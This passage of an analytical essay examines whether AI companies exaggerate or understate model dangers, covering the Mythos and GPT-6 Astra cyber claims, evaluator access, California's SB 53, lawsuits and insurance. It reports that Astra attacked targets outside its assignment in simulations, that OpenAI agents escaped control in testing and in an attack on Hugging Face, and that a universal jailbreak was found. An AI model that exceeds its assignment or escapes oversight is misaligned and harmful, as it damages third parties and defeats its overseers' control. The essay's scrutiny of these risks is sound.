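Hong and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate with the internet alone. If about 66 of 1,000 similar novices succeeded with the internet alone, the interval would be compatible with anywhere from 16 to 172 per 1,000 succeeding with AI. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether AI makes novices much less successful, makes no difference, or more than doubles their chances.

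The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest that AI gives novices a modest benefit. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after they knew few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

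The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 of the 77 would have finished. The trial also shows that high scores on written biology tests don't translate directly into success in the lab. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result doesn't refute the companies' designations, because neither company had claimed that its model could turn a novice into a weapon-maker. Anthropic's threshold also depends on what "significantly" means, and researchers haven't agreed on how much help is too much. If AI did make success 1.4 times as likely, experts might disagree about whether that is significant.

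The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make its results overstate or understate the danger. Participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, all of which would make a real project harder. But they had only eight weeks and four hours of training in using AI, and a determined group could take longer and get better at using it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

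The paper's description of its models includes Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, but not ChatGPT agent. Participants could switch between models, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial and advised on its design. That could raise suspicions of bias, but the researchers registered their main measure of success before the work began, which made it hard to choose a more favorable one later.

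Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's designation and seven months after OpenAI's. Both companies had released newer models by then. Trials with human participants are the most realistic test of a danger, but they may be too slow to inform the decision it concerns. Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial had started, whether to take a precaution that might prove unnecessary or risk releasing the model without it.

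### Three claims about Claude Mythos

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The debate that followed often mixed up three claims: that Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, that it was far ahead of other models, and that it was too dangerous to release. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. Paul, Weiss inferred directly from the decision to withhold Mythos that talk of AI hype had been wrong, but a company can also withhold a weak model.

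Anthropic published much more evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. It said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Decoder describes several of them. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, where an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without noticing it. Anthropic also compared Mythos with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6:

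| Anthropic's test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Fully patched programs it took complete control of | 1 | 10 |

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, soon pointed out that Anthropic hadn't given a false-positive rate, the share of harmless code that the model wrongly flags as flawed. Without it, nobody can tell how useful the model is. A model that reports 5,000 flaws is an extraordinary tool if 4,500 are real, but if only 50 are, programmers have to read 100 reports on average to find each one. Khlaaf's objection applies to the claim of "thousands" of flaws, but not to individual flaws that software makers have confirmed.

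In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the test had been easier than real life because it ran without sandboxing, which keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the computer. He also thought Mythos was only incrementally better than earlier models, and that open models could do a fair amount of the same work.

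Newport noted in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown ones. He considered the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% solid but incremental progress.

The Firefox figures look much less incremental, though they come from the easier conditions Marcus described. The two results may differ because an attack takes several steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete it in 0.6% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it in 35%. A moderate improvement in skill can therefore greatly increase the number of successful attacks, so both sides can cite figures that support them.

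The best-known evidence against the claim that Mythos was far ahead came from Stanislav Fort, an AI security researcher. He tested eight existing open models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight found it. But the models received the flawed piece of code directly, often with hints, according to a report by Fort's company, Aisle, quoted in a reader's comment under Newport's article. The commenter also says that a supposedly separate test by Hugging Face's chief executive was Fort's experiment.

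Finding a flaw in a whole operating system is much harder. Suppose a system has 50,000 pieces of code and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that flags every flawed piece, but also 10% of the sound ones, would look perfect if Fort showed it only the flawed piece. If it had to search the whole system, it would flag the real flaw along with about 5,000 false alarms. Fort's experiment therefore has the same gap that Khlaaf found in Anthropic's evidence. Aisle replies that a well-designed tool can narrow the search before the model looks at the code. That may be true, but Fort's experiment didn't test it.

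### What outsiders found about Mythos

The most useful outside test was the 32-step simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell models. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts at first and later in six of ten. This supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was very capable, but a simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one with staff defending it.

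The Institute's results give less support to the claim that Mythos was far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the same attack in two or three of ten attempts, depending on the report. Even six successes against three is weak evidence of a difference. If nine successes fell at random among twenty attempts, ten per model, one model or the other would get at least six about 37% of the time. Mythos was probably ahead of the publicly available models in early April, but any lead over OpenAI was short or small.

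Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, which are hard to dismiss as false positives because its own programmers judged that they needed fixing. The Decoder also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that AI-written security reports had been poor and almost funny until they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Neither was talking specifically about Mythos. Their accounts suggest that the danger was real, but that several AI models were contributing to it.

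It is harder to judge whether Mythos was too dangerous to release, because that depends on safeguards and on how quickly people can repair their software. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, makes the best case for worrying about a model that finds only flaws that people could have found. Many flaws go undiscovered because experts' time is too expensive to spend looking for them. Suppose a flaw in a small clinic's software is worth $5,000 to a criminal. He won't pay an expert $20,000 to find it, but he might pay $200 for a model to do so. Cheaper searches can therefore increase the danger without any new kind of attack.

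Ingram notes that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting of bankers, and that regulators in Canada and Britain held similar ones. These meetings show that officials took the warning seriously, but not that they had tested it. Ingram also recalls the 1995 release of SATAN, a network-checking tool. One critic compared releasing it to handing a gun to a 12-year-old, but the predicted disaster never came. Ingram concludes that Anthropic may oversell its models and still be right about the danger.

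Anthropic was in effect saying only that Mythos was too dangerous to release with the safeguards it had in April. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model, then make models as capable as Mythos widely available. OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 suggests that it thought existing filters were good enough. Nobody has shown which company was right. A lack of major attacks using GPT-5.5 would support OpenAI's decision, but it wouldn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos with weaker filters.

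### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical" in a month

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra changed quickly. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached its highest danger level for cybersecurity. The preliminary evidence followed on 18 August and the Critical designation on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first statement.

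The sequence is what one would expect from a company still testing. An early statement that a company "cannot rule out" a danger is more useful than silence if the company later gives a clear answer, as OpenAI did. Anthropic, by contrast, remained uncertain about Claude Opus 4 for at least nine months. Hacking tests are faster than biology tests because testers can see within hours, on a computer, whether an attack has worked.

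But the quick release also shows that a danger label is a poor guide to who can use a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale, while OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating, "Critical," and started selling it within two days. OpenAI relied on safeguards. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. The rating therefore described Astra without safeguards, and the remaining risk depended on how well those safeguards worked, which needs separate testing.

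Few outsiders could test the designation, because customers have only the filtered version, but the UK's AI Security Institute had access to a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the institute reported on 28 September that in simulations this version sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, and did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model.

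These results fit OpenAI's claim that Astra is a highly capable hacker. Astra also attacked targets nobody chose, which points to a danger in its behaviour that the designation didn't cover. But a simulation of one kind of attack can't establish that Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The July attack on Hugging Face had shown that OpenAI's agents could do damage outside a simulation, but it was an accident rather than a controlled test of one model.

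The results also came out 25 days after the release began, when OpenAI had already decided how to sell the model. The Institute may have told OpenAI its findings earlier, but customers had to make their decisions without them.

### What the four cases have in common

Outsiders generally confirmed that the models had impressive abilities. GPT-2 wrote text that people believed, and Mythos found software flaws that programmers then fixed. The evidence is least clear for biology, because the models did well on written tests but gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. Predictions of harm were less accurate or remain untested. Claims to be ahead of competitors went out of date soonest. Other groups had reproduced GPT-2 within six months, and a rival roughly matched Mythos within weeks.

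The companies also claimed less in their documents than people remember. OpenAI never wrote that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and neither company claimed in 2025 that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company can still benefit when journalists drop its caveats, and it can usually guess that they will. But its own documents are the right starting point for judging whether it inflated a danger.

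None of the four cases proves that a company inflated a model's dangers, but they are weak evidence that inflation is rare. They are famous cases rather than a random sample, and all four come from two companies. Even a random sample of four would reveal little, because if 30% of all danger claims were inflated and outsiders could always tell, the sample would still include no inflated claims about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). All four cases are also warnings, so they can't show how often companies wrongly call a model safe.

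Outside results arrived faster in 2026 than before, but the fastest ones depended on access that the companies chose to give.

| Case | What the company claimed | Evidence it published | Who could test it | What they found | How much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | People might misuse it for fake news, spam and abuse | A paper, test scores and chosen samples | Four research partners, and groups that built replicas | Convincing text, but no strong evidence of misuse | 6 to 9 months |
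| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, May and July 2025 | The company couldn't rule out, or had no definitive evidence of, serious help with biological weapons | Summaries of tests and of outside testers' views | Researchers with access to unfiltered models, though apparently not to ChatGPT agent | No significant difference in completing the core tasks, in a trial too small to rule out a doubling | 7 to 9 months |
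| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software | Examples of flaws and test scores, but no false-positive rate | The UK's AI Security Institute, partners and software makers | Very capable, but with a short or small lead over OpenAI | Weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | First "cannot rule out", then Critical for cybersecurity | OpenAI's own test results | The UK's AI Security Institute and a small group of testers | Results that fit high capability, and attacks outside its assignment | About 4 weeks after the designation |

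## Tests and penalties that make risk statements more reliable

Outside testing would make companies' statements about danger more reliable by making them easier to check. Fines and lawsuits would help by increasing the penalty for false statements, which is k in the earlier model of exaggeration. Rules on disclosing financial interests would also help, because readers could better understand the companies' motives.

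Tests and penalties work better together. Suppose Larch can gain $10 million from a false claim and would pay a $50 million fine if a regulator caught it. Lying pays on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If better testing raised that chance from 10% to 30%, the same fine would deter Larch.

### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

"Our model can break into hospital networks" is nearly impossible to check, because it could describe one lucky success or a thousand reliable ones. Suppose Larch instead reports that its model took control of 18 out of 40 practice networks, while Alder's best public model took control of 15 under the same conditions. Larch adds that in a separate search its model reported 300 software flaws, of which programmers confirmed 240. Readers need five details to interpret such a report:

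| Detail | What Larch reports | What readers could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 40 practice networks that an outside laboratory chose | Larch may have picked easy networks |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten on each network | One success in ten attempts looks like reliable success |
| Error rate | 60 of the 300 reported flaws were not real | 300 reports look like 300 flaws |
| Comparison model | Alder's model took control of 15 networks | An ability that many models share looks new |
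| Help given | No hints and no source code | The testers' skill looks like the model's |

With these details, readers can see that the comparison is weak evidence, since a gap of three networks out of 40 could easily be due to chance. To judge residual risk, they would also need to know whether Larch's filters were on.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires less than this. Large developers must disclose any involvement of outside evaluators in their published risk assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the law doesn't prescribe a number of attempts or an error rate. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement to publish assessments of models that companies use only internally, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A state office receives confidential summaries of those assessments, so the public can't check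 them.

Even a complete report covers only the conditions the testers tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get results that are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem is worse when testers evaluate many agents working together instead of a single model.

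### Access for outside testers

Outsiders can test a released product without an invitation, but they may lose their accounts or be sued. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop at which many speakers wanted "safe harbors", which are legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems. These protections would make claims about released products easier to check, but they wouldn't give outsiders access to unreleased models.

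Testers also need enough time. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around all the model's relevant safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute couldn't properly test the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards now worked. Companies could avoid this by giving testers time to repeat their tests after the last fix.

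After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigate. The three spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered these less reliable than human researchers.

Sam Altman promised more in September 2026, when he followed Anthropic in agreeing to embed evaluators and said they would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four agreements, whose terms thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out:

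| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
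| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says it will give the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is far more than a customer or an ordinary tester gets, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

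The missing messages matter because whether a company inflated or deflated a risk depends on what it knew when it made the statement. The assessors may find that a model is more dangerous than OpenAI believed, but to learn whether OpenAI understated the danger, they would have to compare its public statements with what its staff told one another. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

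### Who pays the testers and edits their reports

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

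Suppose Larch pays a consultancy $5 million for testing and $100 million for other work. If a damning report created a 10% chance that Larch would end all of this work, publishing it would cost the consultancy an expected $10.5 million, more than the testing contract is worth. At the same risk, a specialist with only the testing contract would lose an expected $0.5 million. The consultancy may still be honest, because its other clients value its reputation, but readers need to know about the $100 million before they decide how much to trust it.

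Evaluators who accept no money from AI companies need other funding. Anthropic is discussing pilot projects with non-profits that would use their own funds. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model". Developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators, which would weaken each company's influence over its own evaluator.

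Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

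That disclosure can help readers judge which models are more likely to have serious problems. Suppose assessors examine 100 models and find serious problems in 20. The companies redact all 20 findings, and also redact trade secrets from ten of the other 80 reports. If they don't mark the cuts, none of the 100 reports shows a serious problem, and readers can only assume that each model has a 20% chance of having one. If the companies mark the cuts, readers know that 20 of the 30 models with redacted reports have a serious problem and that the other 70 models don't. But if the companies redacted something from every report, the marks wouldn't help readers tell which models had problems.

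Apollo's agreement deals with this by letting Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Employees may still hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so an embedded assessor who reports a problem may have less protection than an employee.

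### What California's law punishes

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they exaggerate it or understate it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

But the law would not cover many exaggerations. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in certain ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban also covers only a developer's own frontier models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larch might not break the law if it exaggerated how many browser flaws its model could find, or predicted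 that AI in general would soon be catastrophic.

The fines are also small, since lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. In an earlier example, a warning brought Larch $60 million in extra sales. If the warning were false and Larch were certain to receive the maximum fine, it would still keep $59 million, before counting legal costs and damage to its reputation. Only California's attorney general can seek these fines, so critics have to persuade that office to act.

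The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, provides for rating each new model from one to three in four areas of risk, including loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), citing a Fortune report, says the Midas Project found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking the law and says it assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework.

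The dispute is about missing ratings, so resolving it wouldn't show whether OpenAI described its models' dangers accurately. But if the Midas Project is right, readers have lost a way to compare models, especially on loss of control, which the group says the older framework doesn't assess separately.

Other governments are adding their own rules. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for giving it misleading information. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's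 maximum for one violation. The EU fine mainly discourages understatement, because a company seldom gains by exaggerating danger to its regulator.

### Lawsuits and inquiries so far

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit relies on laws much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that it created a public nuisance (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

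Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of understating risk. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls with constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents were self-reported and are not all confirmed attacks. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has made an extensive effort to understand and address the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

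Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe only $200,000. He also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Either could cost OpenAI much more.

A court could also make OpenAI produce the internal evidence needed to tell whether it deliberately understated risks or made an honest mistake. Bonta's office had already served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, by the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November, the office complained that OpenAI still hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

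In a separate case about more ordinary harms, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe despite repeated warnings from experts. Like California's case, Florida's alleges that the company understated the dangers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could examine both. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, safeguards and privacy, along with some marketing materials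 (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The marketing materials could show whether either company told customers something different from what it knew. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it didn't say whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

### Why investor documents list so many risks

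US law makes a company liable to people who buy its shares if its prospectus misstates a material fact or leaves out one it should have disclosed. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a missing warning, but they have little reason to sue over one that proved too gloomy. Lawyers therefore advise companies to list almost every risk they can think of.

Statements about past events are more informative than warnings about possible ones. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, has allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet and Facebook for saying problems might happen when they already had. The same principle gives an AI company reason to disclose break-ins its models have committed, rather than only warn that they could happen. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed such break-ins, and outsiders can compare those disclosures with the company's earlier incident reports. They can also compare the prospectus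 of SpaceX, which owns xAI, with Elon Musk's public warnings.

Investor law punishes companies that exaggerate their abilities. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for "AI-washing", or making false claims about their use of AI. Investigators could establish what each firm's technology did. They could also check a claim that a model had found 5,000 serious flaws, but not a forecast that its successor might threaten humanity.

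Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, also report that some companies keep their annual reports legally cautious while exaggerating their AI abilities in videos and promotional material. They cite earlier research that found such exaggeration was concentrated just before companies issued shares, which fits Stein's prediction about managers who want a high share price soon.

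Wen and Guo compare what Chinese listed companies claim with evidence that is expensive to fake, such as patents, hiring and computing equipment. They study firms that overstate their use of AI, but readers could use a similar method to check whether developers overstate danger. If Larch calls its model a grave security threat but doesn't spend heavily on guarding it, Larch has either exaggerated the threat or neglected it.

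### What happens when fines run in one direction

Penalties that punish only one kind of error can make statements less informative. Suppose an AI company called Larch can either warn that its model is dangerous or say nothing. A warning costs it $2 million in contracts. Regulators always find out later whether the model was dangerous, and each fine is $20 million.

| What regulators fine | When Larch warns |
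|---|---|
| Nothing | Never |
| Silence about a dangerous model | If it thinks the chance of danger is above 10% |
| Warnings about a harmless model | Never |
| Both | If it thinks the chance of danger is above 55% |

If regulators fine only silence, staying silent about a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous costs Larch an expected $2 million, the same as a warning. If most new models carry at least that much risk, Larch will warn about most of them, and readers will learn little from each warning. If regulators instead fine only false warnings, Larch pays nothing for silence, so it says nothing even when it is certain that the model is dangerous.

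Fining both errors makes a warning more informative, but it also leads Larch to say nothing about a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, even though that chance was enough to justify costly safeguards in the first section's example. This happens because Larch has to choose between two extreme statements, and neither fits a 20% chance.

A regulator could instead ask Larch for the probability that its model is dangerous and fine it, say, $20 million times the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counting danger as 1 and safety as 0. If Larch believes the chance is 20%, its expected fine is $3.2 million if it states 20%, $4 million if it states zero, and $16 million if it states 100%. Larch minimizes its expected fine by stating what it believes, although it would still distort its figure a little if investors rewarded exaggeration.

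This works only if someone eventually observes the outcome, and safeguards may prevent a dangerous model from doing visible harm. The regulator could avoid this problem by asking Larch to predict the result of a specific outside test, such as whether the model will complete a simulated attack.

### Should the law protect sincere warnings that prove wrong?

The best reason for SB 53's good-faith exemption is that justified warnings often prove wrong. If a company warns about five models that each have a 20% chance of being dangerous, it should expect four of them to be harmless. A law that punished the company for those four warnings would also discourage it from warning about the dangerous model.

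Companies also have other reasons to keep quiet. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that even a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because silence is probably safer. Large developers must publish reports, but they can stop giving interviews and writing essays. Bonta's lawsuit adds to the pressure to stay silent. CBS News reports that he noted OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that public warnings could later be used as evidence against them.

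The main objection is that a company can easily claim to have been sincere, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. A company might avoid tests that could undermine a profitable warning. False alarms also harm other people. If Larch's warning leads 1,000 hospitals to spend $50,000 each on unnecessary defences, the hospitals lose $50 million and may ignore the next warning.

California partly addresses this objection by requiring statements to be reasonable as well as sincere. Companies would find the exemption harder to abuse if they had to file their evidence with a regulator when they issued a warning and correct the warning when the evidence changed. A court could then judge the statement by what the company knew at the time. The same rule should apply to sincere reassurances that turn out to be wrong.

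Companies should get less protection for failing to disclose incidents that have already happened. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". A reporting deadline would make that promise enforceable without requiring companies to make predictions.

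### Insurance as a price on both errors

An insurer has reason to dislike both exaggeration and false reassurance. Suppose Larch buys $1 billion of cover against a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $5 million. If Larch told the insurer the chance was 2%, it would pay $20 million. If it knowingly said 0.1%, it would pay only $1 million, but the insurer might refuse to pay after a catastrophe. Larch could also show the insurer tests that it wouldn't publish.

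The insurer would discourage Larch from exaggerating danger to investors only if it based the premium on the same public statements. If Larch could give the insurer a more reassuring account in private, the insurance would do little to make Larch's public statements more accurate.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could reduce catastrophic accidents if the government required a few major developers to buy cover for them. He favours a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care whether the others were hiding a danger. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it didn't fund his research.

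He also lists ways insurance has failed in other industries. Insurers have charged too little to win customers, and have encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Nobody yet has the accident records needed to tell whether the right premium for a frontier model is $5 million or $50 million, so the first insurers would depend heavily on the same tests and company statements as everyone else.
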